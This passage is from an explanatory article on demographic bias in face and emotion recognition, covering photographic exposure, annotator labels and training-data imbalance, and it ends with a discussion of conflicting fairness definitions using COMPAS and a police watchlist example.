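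### Light, skin colour and missed matches

The quality of the photographs can matter more than the mix of people in the training data. Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer tested a network trained on equal numbers of men and women. It missed 0.05% of women's matches and 0.01% of men's in high-quality photographs with a plain background, but 73% of women's and 48% of men's in a collection of celebrity images and video frames from the web.

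Poor lighting affects photographs of people differently depending on their skin tone. A camera can capture only a limited range of brightness, so if the exposure is too short, the details of a dark-skinned face merge into near-black. Too much light makes the details of a fair face merge into near-white. NIST names both as causes of missed matches. It adds that an operator who doesn't adjust the camera for very tall or very short people will photograph them from below or above.

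In a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, Cook and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of skin colour on eleven commercial systems with several hundred volunteers. Albiero and colleagues (2021) note that the systems were automated photo kiosks that all fed the same matching software, so the differences between them came from how they took the pictures. According to a summary in *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021), volunteers whose skin reflected less light took longer to get through and had lower similarity scores between photos of the same person, though lower scores don't necessarily mean more missed matches.

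Dark skin doesn't seem to raise the rate of false matches in the same way. Krishnapriya and colleagues tested this in *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*, using only Black men in MORPH so that differences between races could not confuse the result. They took pairs of different men whose scores were high enough to risk a false match and compared them with pairs from the middle of the score range. If dark skin caused false matches, it should have been more common among the high-scoring pairs, but human raters found almost the same distribution of skin tones in both sets. This was true for both recognition systems they tested.

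The team repeated the test after correcting the colours of the photographs, because apparent skin tone varied so much from picture to picture, and got the same result. In 150 uncorrected photographs of one Black man, an automated rating mostly placed him in the three lightest of six skin-tone categories. The test covered only men from one group, very few of whom had light skin, but its results are evidence against the popular claim that errors of every kind increase as skin gets darker.

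### Hair, make-up and the visible face

Face recognition systems miss more matches for women than for men. *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues, 2020), an early attempt to find the cause, compared only photographs with neutral expressions, then only those with the head level, and then only those with no hair or hat over the forehead. The gap between men and women persisted each time. Its persistence when heads were level is evidence against the common theory that the systems do worse on women because women are shorter on average and cameras photograph them from above.

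In 2021, Albiero and colleagues studied the whole face instead of just the forehead. They used software to mark which parts of each picture showed skin or facial features and which showed hair, neck or clothing. In most MORPH photographs of women, the face took up 25% to 45% of the picture given to the recognition software, compared with 45% to 70% for most men. Women's hair more often covered their ears and the sides of their faces, and their faces were smaller on average.

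To test whether the amount of visible face mattered, the researchers blacked out the areas in both women's and men's photographs that rarely showed any face in the women's. They then paired each photograph of a woman with the photograph of a man that showed the most similar parts of the face. In the MORPH photographs, women's false non-match rate was now equal to men's or slightly lower, for both Black and white people. Among the Asian celebrities, the gap between women and men shrank but didn't disappear.

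Make-up accounted for some of the remaining difference between the sexes. When the researchers also matched men and women on how many photographs showed make-up, white women's results improved further relative to white men's, and the gap between male and female Asian celebrities narrowed again.

The procedure removes an advantage from men without helping women, so it can identify a cause of the bias but doesn't fix it. Its effect was also limited to missed matches. Women in MORPH still had more false matches than men after every adjustment.

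Hair is one of many features that affect recognition. In *A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases Beyond Demographics*, Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2021) tested how 47 attributes affected two recognition networks, using a collection of 3.3 million photographs. Accessories, hairstyles, hair colour, face shape and unusual facial features all had strong effects. Many of these effects could be explained by how much of the face was visible, how likely the feature was to change over time, and how unusual it was. Some attributes, such as hairstyle, also vary with sex or ethnicity, so a difference that looks demographic may partly reflect how people wear their hair. Albiero and colleagues left the effect of beards and moustaches on men's results for later research.

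### How much each cause explains

Better photography should prevent many of the missed matches caused by poor exposure. Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, measured the brightness of facial skin in 127,319 MORPH photographs on a scale from 0 to 255. The average was 139 for Black men, 144 for Black women, 188 for white men and 191 for white women. They recommend that operators adjust the lighting for each person, since one setting for everybody leaves some people's photographs too dark and others' too bright.

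False matches are a separate problem, but exposure affects them too. Wu and colleagues sorted the photographs into five bands, from the darkest 5% to the brightest 5%, with the middle band covering 70% of them. They set the threshold for each of two systems so that white men had an FMR of 1 in 10,000 overall. The table compares pairs of strangers whose photographs were both in the middle band with pairs whose photographs were both in the most extreme band, the darkest for Black people and the brightest for white people.

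| Group | ArcFace, middle band | ArcFace, extreme band | Commercial system, middle band | Commercial system, extreme band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0096% | 0.0255% | 0.0096% | 0.0166% |
| White women | 0.0359% | 0.1014% | 0.0528% | 0.0921% |
| Black men | 0.0374% | 0.0462% | 0.0034% | 0.0051% |
| Black women | 0.3273% | 0.5188% | 0.0263% | 0.0285% |

When both pictures are too dark or both are too bright, they contain less of the detail needed to tell two people apart, and the false match rate (FMR) rises by a factor of between 1.1 and 2.8. But when one picture is dark and the other bright, pictures of two different people get lower similarity scores, and the FMR falls. Pictures of the same person also get lower scores, which causes more missed matches.

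These effects nearly cancel out across a whole collection. A rough calculation from Wu and colleagues' figures for each combination of bands puts Black women's FMR with ArcFace at about 33 times white men's when nearly all pairs are counted, and 34 times when only pairs in the middle band are counted. Correcting the worst exposures would therefore not have narrowed this gap. However, the middle band is wide, and the Black women in it probably still had darker pictures than the white men, so adjusting the lighting for each person might help more than the calculation suggests.

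Changing the algorithm made far more difference. In the middle band, Black women's false match rate was 34 times white men's with ArcFace, but 2.7 times with the commercial system. Black men's rate was nearly four times white men's with ArcFace, but about a third of it with the commercial system. Both tests used the same photographs, so much of ArcFace's racial gap must come from how its developers built and trained it. The commercial system's licence didn't allow Wu and colleagues to name it, which makes it hard for others to find out what its developer did differently.

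The gap between the sexes changed much less. In the middle band, white women had 4 to 6 times as many false matches as white men with both systems, and Black women had 8 to 9 times as many as Black men. This could be partly because both developers used too few photographs of women. But in 2021, Albiero and colleagues tested a network trained on equal numbers of men and women, and women in the MORPH dataset still had the higher false match rate. Real likeness between women's faces may therefore explain more of the gap between the sexes than facial similarity explains of the gap between races.

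## How does bias get into emotion recognition?

Emotion recognition has the same problems with photographs and training data as face recognition, and its labels are also harder to verify. A developer can usually check whether two pictures show the same person, but the label "angry" on a training photograph is only somebody's opinion of the face, or the instruction an actor received before posing. If those opinions are biased against some groups, the model learns the bias as correct, and ordinary accuracy tests can't detect it.

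### How developers build an emotion classifier

Most systems sort faces into six emotions that the psychologist Paul Ekman proposed as universal (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise), usually with a neutral category and sometimes contempt. To train such a system, a developer needs thousands of photographs already labeled with these categories.

Researchers can collect labelled faces by bringing volunteers into a laboratory, telling them which expression to pose and using the instruction as the label. The 70 people in KDEF, a Swedish collection, each posed six emotions and a neutral face. Researchers can also gather faces from the web and have annotators say what each one expresses. AffectNet, one of the largest such collections, has about 420,000 hand-labelled faces. RAF-DB is much smaller, but about 40 annotators judged each picture.

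A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, much as in face recognition. A final layer, called the head, turns that list into a score for each emotion. Training adjusts the network until the highest score usually matches the label. The developer then tests the network on new photographs, typically labeled by the same annotators.

Suppose those annotators label 1,000 neutral faces from each of two groups, and call 200 angry in the first group (20%) but 50 in the second (5%). A model that copies them perfectly scores 100% against their labels for both groups, so comparing its error rates would show no gap, even though it calls four times as many neutral faces angry in the first group as in the second.

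A second model might treat the groups alike, labeling 50 neutral faces in each as angry. Its labels must differ from the annotators' on at least 150 of the first group's faces, so its measured accuracy for that group can be at most 85%. A developer who chose between the two models by accuracy, or by how equal their accuracy was across groups, would pick the biased one.

### Groups missing from the training data

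Image collections gathered from the web contain few faces from some groups. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Heritage*, used software to estimate the race and sex of the people in 282,853 AffectNet training images. About 68% appeared to be white, 7% Black, and less than 2% each Indian and Southeast Asian. Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor (2025), in *Faces of Fairness*, combined AffectNet with three other web collections and estimated that 98% of the faces were between 16 and 53 years old. Age-estimation software makes mistakes, but children and old people are clearly scarce in these collections.

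Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026), in *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, tested five openly available models on children's faces. All five were trained on AffectNet and, as far as the published records show, none was trained on a collection of children's faces. The models correctly labelled 66% to 96% of posed studio portraits of children, but only 49% to 64% of a more varied set of children aged two to eight. In the varied set, they labelled fearful faces as surprised more often than as fearful.

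These scores don't prove that the models do worse on children than on adults. The same five models correctly labelled only 44% to 68% of AffectNet's own test faces, which are mostly adult, and two of them did better on the varied portraits of children. A more informative pattern is that the models were right, on average, for 69% of the children with closed mouths but only 46% of those with open mouths. The two sets had different mixes of emotions, which explains some of the difference, but a like-for-like comparison still left a gap of 10 to 21 percentage points. Hallmen and colleagues suspect that the adult training pictures rarely showed a dropped jaw except in surprise.

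To locate the failure, the researchers left the rest of each network unchanged and trained only a new head on photographs of some of the children. Accuracy on other children rose from 48–66% to 75–91%. The networks had evidently already learned to distinguish children's expressions, but the old heads mislabeled them. However, the retrained heads did not improve accuracy on other collections of children's photographs, so they may have learned the peculiarities of the collection they were trained on.

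The models also did worse on South Asian children (53% correct) than on white (61%) or Black children (60%). Hallmen and colleagues suggest this is because South Asian faces are too rare in the training data, but they had pictures of only ten South Asian children. The nearly equal results for Black and white children are evidence against the idea that darker skin alone causes the errors.

### Happy women and angry men

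A dataset with equal numbers of men and women can still teach a model a stereotype if the women are mostly smiling and the men are not. AffectNet's training images are almost exactly half women, but the emotion labels are distributed very differently between women and men. The shares below come from the counts in *Biased Heritage*, and fear, disgust and surprise make up the rest.

| Label | Share of women's pictures | Share of men's pictures | Share of Black people's pictures | Share of white people's pictures |
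|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 55.8% | 38.8% | 43.2% | 49.1% |
| Neutral | 23.6% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 24.8% |
| Sad | 7.8% | 10.1% | 9.8% | 8.4% |
| Angry | 4.9% | 12.7% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

Such a pattern can bias a model even if every label is right. A network that makes as few mistakes as possible on this collection will use any clue that helps, and a person's sex is usually visible. For a face that could be either angry or happy, the best guess follows from Bayes' rule:

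odds of angry, given the face and sex = odds of angry for that sex × P(face | angry) / P(face | happy)

AffectNet has 0.33 angry men for every happy man, but only 0.087 angry women for every happy woman. An ambiguous expression might be three times as common among angry people as among happy ones. The odds that a man with this expression is angry would then be 0.33 × 3, or about 1, which is a 50% chance. For a woman, they would be about 0.26, or a 21% chance. A model trained on AffectNet would be right to make that distinction on AffectNet, but it would also make it in places where women are angry as often as men.

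Dominguez-Catena and colleagues tested how much of this reaches a trained model by creating biased collections on purpose. They first cut AffectNet down until each emotion had equal numbers of men and women, or of five racial groups. They then skewed the data in three ways, keeping the number of pictures and the mix of emotions the same:

- They changed one group's share of the pictures across all emotions.
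- They changed its share among happy faces only.
- They raised its share among angry faces while lowering it among sad ones, or did the reverse.

This gave them 66 combinations, and they trained each one three times, for 198 models. They then compared the models' results across groups using seven measures of bias.

In the experiments on sex, linking anger to one sex and sadness to the other generally had the greatest effect, followed by linking happiness alone to one sex. Changing the overall share of women had the least effect. Across all the experiments, the rank correlation between the strength of the emotion–group link and the model's bias ranged from 0.53 to 0.70, depending on the measure, while the correlation between overall imbalance and bias was close to zero. When only the imbalance varied, it did affect bias, and its correlation with one measure reached 0.83.

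A developer with limited money might therefore do better to find photographs of angry women and happy men than to equalise the total number of men and women. However, the experiments exclude the people most likely to be underrepresented, because AffectNet had too few Indian and Southeast Asian faces to include them. The experiments also treated AffectNet's labels as correct, so they couldn't detect any prejudice among its annotators.

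The same stereotype may be present in the much larger collections used for image generators. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) analysed 79,902 faces from a collection of billions of captioned web images. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no link, it found a link of 0.42 between men and anger and 0.19 between women and happiness. But the emotion labels came from a single classifier rather than from people, and that classifier gets about a third of AffectNet's test faces wrong. It may have learned from its own training data to label men as angry, in which case some of the measured bias comes from the classifier rather than the images.

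### Annotators who read the same expression differently

Women may smile more than men in web photographs, so a dataset with more women labeled happy doesn't show that annotators are biased. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (Chen and Joo, 2021) controlled for this by comparing the labels given to men and women who were moving the same facial muscles.

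Psychologists have a coding system that divides expressions into "action units", each a small movement such as lowering the brow. It defines a happy face by two of them, raised cheeks (AU6) and lip corners pulled up (AU12). Chen and Joo call the labels unbiased if

P(labelled happy | AU6, AU12, man) = P(labelled happy | AU6, AU12, woman)

They used software to detect the movements. The software was equally accurate for men and women on 24,600 pictures that experts had coded by hand. They then counted how often people with the same movements were labeled "happy".

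| Collection | Both movements: men | Both movements: women | Lip corners only: men | Lip corners only: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF (laboratory) | 83.8% | 77.1% | – | – |
| CFD (laboratory) | 88.4% | 89.0% | 38.3% | 48.7% |
| ExpW (web) | 80.1% | 87.0% | 66.3% | 77.0% |
| RAF-DB (web) | 80.8% | 90.5% | 82.2% | 86.8% |
| AffectNet (web) | 77.8% | 86.0% | 60.8% | 72.5% |

In all three web collections, women were more likely than men to be labeled "happy" for the same facial movements, and men were more likely to be labeled "angry". Sex still predicted the "happy" label after Chen and Joo controlled for the intensity of the movements, so a difference in how broadly people smile doesn't explain that result.

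They found no significant bias in the laboratory collections, and suggest this is because experts had checked those labels more carefully. The evidence for that contrast is weak. In CFD, the gap for faces with only the lip corners raised was 10 points, about as large as in the web collections, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

Chen and Joo also checked whether a model learns the bias. They trained a classifier on ExpW and tested it on CFD photographs in which 36.3% of the men and 36.3% of the women were happy. It classified 39.2% of the women as happy but 33.4% of the men. They then randomly changed some of the training labels until men and women with the same facial movements were equally likely to be labelled happy, and retrained the classifier. The gap fell from 5.7 points to 0.5. The second classifier's training pictures were also more evenly balanced, which may have helped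 narrow the gap, but the result is strong evidence that biased labels contribute to it.

Models can also pass the bias on to new data. A network trained on AffectNet's hand-labelled pictures labelled another 540,000, and it too labelled women "happy" more often than men with the same facial movements.

The evidence on race is less clear. Psychologists have found that people see Black children as angry more often than white children, according to *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*. Chen and Joo, however, found no systematic racial bias in the "happy" labels, though they warn that their collections were overwhelmingly white. In AffectNet, the share of people labeled angry is 8.8% for both Black and white people. That doesn't rule out prejudice, because the Black people in the pictures might have been scowling less often, but a model can't learn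 from these overall rates that Black people are angry more often than white people.

### Posed expressions in place of spontaneous ones

Developers turned to web photographs partly because they wanted natural expressions, but many people in those photographs are posing too. In the 2025 audit, two researchers judged 46.5% of 381 pictures from AffectNet and 35.3% of 380 pictures from RAF-DB to be posed.

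The researchers had to invent much of their method for identifying posed expressions. They counted a smile as posed if the lips were parted and curled but the cheeks weren't raised. For other expressions, they looked for recognisable actors in film scenes, plain studio backgrounds, or a person staring straight into the camera under strong artificial light. These rules will label some sincere expressions as posed and miss convincing poses photographed outdoors. The researchers also sampled each emotion equally, but nearly half of the AffectNet faces with one of the seven main labels are labelled happy, so the percentages don't describe the collections as a whole.

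Testing a classifier on posed faces overstates its accuracy. The models that Hallmen and colleagues tested did best on studio portraits, where most got at least 89% right. On one set of videos of children reacting spontaneously, the models got 30% to 42% right, and a program that always answered "happy" would have scored 34%. Video is also harder because children talk and move, and most frames catch them between expressions.

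It is less certain that posing makes errors more unequal between groups. The audit plausibly suggests that actors may perform stereotypes of their sex or race, which a model would then learn, but it didn't measure this. Prejudice may also influence annotators more when they label smiles without raised cheeks. In ExpW and AffectNet, the gap between men and women was larger for faces with only the lip corners raised than for faces with the cheeks raised too, but in RAF-DB it was smaller.

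Having every volunteer pose every emotion in a laboratory helps fairness in one respect, because no emotion is overrepresented in any one group. But this produces a small collection of artificial expressions, which may be a poor guide to the expressions people make in everyday life. Whether even those expressions show what people feel is a separate dispute.

### Rhue's basketball players

In the best-known test of commercial emotion software, *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Rhue (2018) ran official portraits of professional basketball players through products from Face++ and Microsoft. The portraits suited the test because they all showed men of similar age and build, in similar clothes, looking at the camera.

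Rhue summarizes the results for 400 photographs for a general audience in The Conversation's *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*. On average, Face++ rated Black players twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft's product rated them three times as contemptuous.

Rhue compared players with similar smiles, because Black players might have smiled less. Face++ gave Darren Collison, who is Black, a smile score of 48.7 out of 100 and Gordon Hayward, who is white, 48.1. But it rated Collison 39.2% happy and 27% angry, and Hayward 59.7% happy and 0.13% angry. The same difference appeared across the whole set. With Microsoft's product, the gap was greatest when a player's expression was ambiguous, and it disappeared as the smile widened.

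One would expect this pattern if the software relied on a stereotype when the face showed little clear evidence of emotion, as in the calculation for men and women above. But a smile score doesn't cover the whole face. Two men can smile equally while one lowers his brow, and Rhue's control wouldn't account for that difference. The study also covered only young male athletes and two products as they were in 2018, so its figures shouldn't be used to describe software on sale now.

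### Later audits of emotion models

The 2025 audit tested two research models, one trained on AffectNet and the other on RAF-DB, on the racially varied FairFace collection. Among the faces that the models labelled with a negative emotion (anger, sadness, contempt or disgust), 23.4% of white people were in fact smiling, compared with 33% of Black people, 35.2% of Indians and 37.7% of Southeast Asians. Neutral faces followed a similar pattern, at 32.7% for white people and 51.2% for Black people.

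The researchers conclude that the models are biased against people who aren't white. They may be right, but their measure can differ between groups even when a model makes errors at the same rate in every group. Suppose a model wrongly labels 5% of smiling faces in every group as negative and recognises every frown. If one group has 1,000 smiling faces and 100 frowning ones, 50 of its 150 negative results are smiles, or 33%. If another has 1,000 smiling faces and 160 frowning ones, the figure is 50 out of 210, or 24%. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to calculate the share of all smiling faces in each group that the models got wrong.

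Hosseini and colleagues trained seven models on 404,755 pictures from the four web collections combined and tested them on another 22,858. POSTER and CEPrompt are specialised for expressions, ViT is a general-purpose image model, CLIP links images with text, and the other three are older image networks. For each model, the researchers computed four measures of the difference between groups, took the result for the worst emotion on each measure, and averaged these results into a bias score from 0 to 100.

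| Model | Average accuracy | Bias by age | Bias by sex | Bias by race | Overall bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POSTER | 62.4% | 7.8 | 17.0 | 21.8 | 15.5 |
| CEPrompt | 61.7% | 7.6 | 14.6 | 23.9 | 15.4 |
| ViT | 59.2% | 9.8 | 19.0 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| MobileNet | 57.3% | 6.5 | 16.6 | 23.8 | 15.6 |
| XceptionNet | 57.1% | 9.0 | 15.1 | 21.9 | 15.3 |
| ResNet | 54.7% | 9.2 | 12.7 | 22.1 | 14.6 |
| CLIP | 47.5% | 11.6 | 18.4 | 20.2 | 16.7 |

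Accuracy is a poor guide to fairness here. ViT was the third most accurate model and the most biased, while ResNet was the second least accurate and the least biased. Race had the highest score with every model, and age the lowest.

The ranking of the five models in the middle and at the bottom means little, since their overall scores differ by only one point. One of the four measures, the ratio of missed cases to false alarms, also produces much larger numbers than the others and dominates the average. Without it, the overall scores run from 10.7 to 12.8, and CLIP and ViT are still the two worst. CLIP may have done badly because Hosseini and colleagues retrained only its head, so the result doesn't show that models of its kind are always more biased.

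A more basic problem is that the scores treat the annotators' labels as correct. A model could get a low bias score by reproducing the annotators' prejudices equally well for everyone. The race labels came from software that, according to *Unmasking LAION-5B*, gets race right only 68% of the time on FairFace, so the real gaps between races may be larger.

Chatbots that accept pictures can now label emotions without any special training. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested an earlier generation of them, including Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled more than 60% of the faces correctly, while GPT-5 labelled less than 25% correctly, mostly because it answered "neutral" when a picture was blurred. The results were broken down by emotion but not by race, sex or age, so they can't show whether these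 models share the biases of specialised systems. Labelling blurred faces "neutral" could itself cause a difference in accuracy between groups if one group's pictures were blurred more often.

Language models absorb some human prejudices about faces. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, researchers asked models which face looked more competent. GPT-5 made the choice they expected from human stereotypes in 94% of 600 judgements, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 96%. Those experiments concerned character rather than emotion. Researchers could run a comparable test for emotion by showing a model the same expression on faces of different races and sexes and checking whether its answer changed. They would not need annotators to decide the right answer.

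## Which kind of fairness should a system meet, and can it meet them all?

To make a system fair, engineers need a definition of fairness that they can check against its results. Researchers have proposed dozens. The best-known definitions each express a sensible moral idea, but they contradict one another when the thing a system looks for is more common in one group than in another. Somebody then has to choose between them, and better engineering can make the choice easier but rarely removes the need for it. The largest gaps in face recognition error rates have other causes, so this conflict does not excuse them.

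### Four definitions of fairness

Suppose police point a camera at a crowd, and the software flags anyone whose face resembles somebody on a watchlist. Some passers-by are wanted, meaning they are on the list. Each definition of fairness compares how the system treats two groups, A and B.

Demographic parity requires the system to flag the same share of each group:

P(flagged | A) = P(flagged | B)

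Demographic parity rests on the moral claim that neither group should get more than its share of a benefit or a burden. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, consider it suitable for decisions such as hiring and lending, where past records probably reflect prejudice and nobody agrees on the right answers. Many emotion labels have the same problem. Demographic parity makes little sense for a watchlist, because even a system that made no mistakes would violate it if more members of one group were wanted.

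Equalised odds requires the true positive rate and the false positive rate each to be the same for both groups:

P(flagged | wanted, A) = P(flagged | wanted, B)

P(flagged | not wanted, A) = P(flagged | not wanted, B)

The argument for equalised odds is that people who are alike in the relevant respect should face the same risk of a mistake. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, point out that innocent people in a group with higher risk scores have done nothing to deserve them. In face verification, equalised odds means that every group has the same false match rate (FMR) and the same false non-match rate (FNMR), which are the rates NIST compares.

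Equal precision, also known as predictive parity, concerns only the people the system flags. Precision is the share of them who really are wanted:

P(wanted | flagged, A) = P(wanted | flagged, B)

The idea is that an alert should be an equally good reason to stop somebody, whichever group they belong to.

Calibration makes the same demand of each individual score:

P(wanted | score s, A) = P(wanted | score s, B), for every s

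Without calibration, two people with the same score can have different chances of being wanted, and an officer who knows this has a reason to treat them differently because of their group. For face verification, Brown and Russell (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, say that when two photographs have a given similarity, the probability that they show the same person should not depend on the group. Precision can still differ between groups in a calibrated system. If most of one group's alerts come from scores just above the threshold and most of the other's from much higher scores, alerts about the first group will be right less often.

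Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both involve false alarms. Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate the difference with wrongful imprisonment. In their analogy, precision depends on what share of prisoners are innocent, while the false positive rate is the share of innocent people who are in prison.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 two organisations used different definitions of fairness to judge COMPAS, software that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending, and each had figures to support its conclusion. The dispute began when American journalists at ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked whether they were arrested again over the next two years. Courts there used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to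 release before trial. The percentages below come from ProPublica's counts and treat any score above 4 as a prediction that the person will reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Labelled higher risk | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Non-reoffenders labelled higher risk (false positive rate) | 44.8% | 23.5% |
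| Reoffenders labelled low risk (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Higher-risk labels that proved right (precision) | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica called COMPAS biased because it made opposite mistakes for Black and white defendants. Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk label, while white reoffenders were more often labelled low risk. ProPublica was in effect asking for equalised odds. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, defended it on equal precision, replying that a higher-risk label was right about equally often for both races. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked the data and found that COMPAS did have roughly equal precision and was roughly calibrated. Northpointe also said that the test served its customers well. ProPublica answered that those customers were mainly judges, and that the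 test looked very different to the defendants it wrongly classified as future criminals.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how the journalists had selected cases by date. The error raised the overall reoffending rate in their data from 36.2% to 45.1%, which made the precision figures look better than they should. Correcting it hardly changed the false positive rate, because that rate counts only people who didn't reoffend, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

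A deeper problem is that the data record arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, the difference in base rates partly reflects policing, and a score that predicts arrests equally well for both groups may still overstate how often that group commits crimes.

### Why the definitions conflict

Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ, as they did in Broward County, a program that makes any false alarms can't have both equal precision and equal error rates. The proof needs only counting. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates:

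correct alerts = N × p × TPR

false alerts = N × (1 − p) × FPR

If PPV stands for precision, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alerts for every correct one. Dividing the second line by the first gives the same ratio, and rearranging produces

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Now give two groups the same precision and the same true positive rate. If p differs between them, FPR has to differ too.

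The COMPAS figures show how large the effect can be. Suppose that for both groups the software had found 72% of reoffenders and been right about 63% of the people it flagged, as it was for Black defendants. The false positive rate would then have been 45% for Black defendants and 27% for white ones, a gap of 17 points compared with 21 in the real data. Suppose instead that both error rates had been the same for white defendants as for Black defendants. A higher-risk label would then have been right for 63% of Black defendants but only 51% of white ones, and Northpointe could no longer have claimed equal precision.

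Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They asked for three things:

- Within each group, the scores should be true probabilities, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 turn out to be positive cases.
- The average score of positive cases should be the same in both groups.
- The average score of negative cases should be the same in both groups.

Their theorem says that a system can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the system predicts perfectly. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a proof that takes only a few lines. Let y be the average score of positive cases and x that of negative cases, the same in both groups. If the scores are true probabilities, each group's average score equals its base rate, so

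p = p × y + (1 − p) × x

Subtracting group B's version of this equation from group A's leaves

p_A − p_B = (p_A − p_B) × (y − x)

Either the base rates are equal, or y − x is 1. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a difference of 1 means every positive case scores 1 and every negative case scores 0. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, so it applies to human judges as well as neural networks.

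Smola and Smola show that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can meet even two of these three criteria: demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration. They trace the argument back to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed competing definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests and found that they couldn't all be met at once.

They also prove that no finite list of fairness criteria can certify that a system is fair. Each criterion compares an average across the two groups. The groups can match on every average in the list and still differ in a way that another criterion would detect, even when their base rates are equal. The theorem counts any difference between the groups' data as a violation of some criterion, including differences that nobody has a reason to care about, so the result is less alarming than it sounds.

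### A worked example with a watchlist

The same arithmetic applies to live face recognition. Suppose 100,000 people from each group walk past a police camera. The system finds 90% of wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds. But more of the people in group A are on the watchlist.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted people in the crowd | 100 | 20 |
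| Correct alerts | 90 | 18 |
| False alerts | about 100 | about 100 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 47% | 15% |

An innocent person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alert in either group. But an officer who acts on an alert will be wrong about 53% of the time in group A and 85% in group B.

The system can be equally precise for both groups only if its error rates differ between them. To achieve this while still finding 90% of wanted people, it would have to cut group B's false alerts from 100 to 20. Innocent people in group A would then be five times as likely as those in group B to set off an alert. The base rates in this example also depend on police decisions about whom to put on the list and where to put the camera.

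None of this justifies the differences in false match rates that NIST measures. The 2023 Innovatrics algorithm had a false match rate of about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65 and 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 travellers in each group uses the passport of a stranger from the same group. The base rates are then equal, so the theorem doesn't apply. But about 1 in 72,000 of the accepted Nigerian women would be impostors, compared with 1 in 16 million of the accepted Polish men. The system is therefore unfair in both error rates and precision, even though the two definitions of fairness don't conflict in this case.

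### How serious the conflict is in practice

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that the theorem matters less than it seems because hardly anybody needs exact equality. They counted the combinations of error rates and precision that two groups could have without breaking Chouldechova's equation, in steps of one percentage point and across a wide range of base rates. They found 3,640 combinations when they required exact equality and 199,314 when they allowed gaps of up to 10 points. They found the most combinations when both base rates were near 50% and fewer when both were low.

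They also looked for fair selections in five real datasets. For predicting employment in New York, where base rates ranged from 42% to 50% across four racial groups, they found one for every number of people the program might have to select. For one Ukrainian exam result, with base rates of 4% for girls and 11% for boys, they found none. Their search used the correct answers to select people, so finding a fair selection proves only that one exists, not that a program could find it without knowing the answers.

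A fixed margin also means little when the rates are as small as a watchlist's. In the example above, cutting group B's false alerts from 100 to 24 would raise its precision to 43%, within five points of group A's. The false alert rates, 0.1% for group A and 0.024% for group B, would also be well within five points of each other. The system would pass, although innocent people in group A would be four times as likely to set off an alert. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) instead compares groups by the ratio of their risks, which makes such a difference visible.

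Another way around the conflict is to apply the definitions at different stages. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes a result by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, who worked out when a calibrated score can lead to yes-or-no decisions with equal error rates. That would satisfy part of each side's case in the COMPAS dispute. But Chouldechova's equation still applies to the decisions, so if the base rates differ, the precision of those decisions will too.

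Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer to choose the fairness measure according to the harm an error could cause. If police use face recognition to find people with outstanding warrants, a false positive can lead to an unjustified arrest. If a government uses it to check compliance with visa conditions, a false negative can make someone look non-compliant and might lead to their deportation. A tester should therefore compare false positives between groups in the police system and false negatives in the visa system.

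This narrows the choice but doesn't always settle it. For police misidentification, Mittelstadt and colleagues list both equal precision and equal false positive rates as suitable, but these two conflict in the watchlist example. Equal false positive rates seem the better choice there, because an innocent passer-by's risk of an alert then doesn't depend on their group. Police can allow for lower precision by telling officers how often alerts are right and requiring a further check before a stop. Precision also changes whenever the police edit the watchlist, so a developer can't guarantee it in advance.

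The conflict disappears if a system never makes mistakes, and Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, show what happens on the way there. For yes-or-no outcomes and a score that is calibrated across the whole population, they prove that

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (A's share of positive cases − A's share of negative cases)

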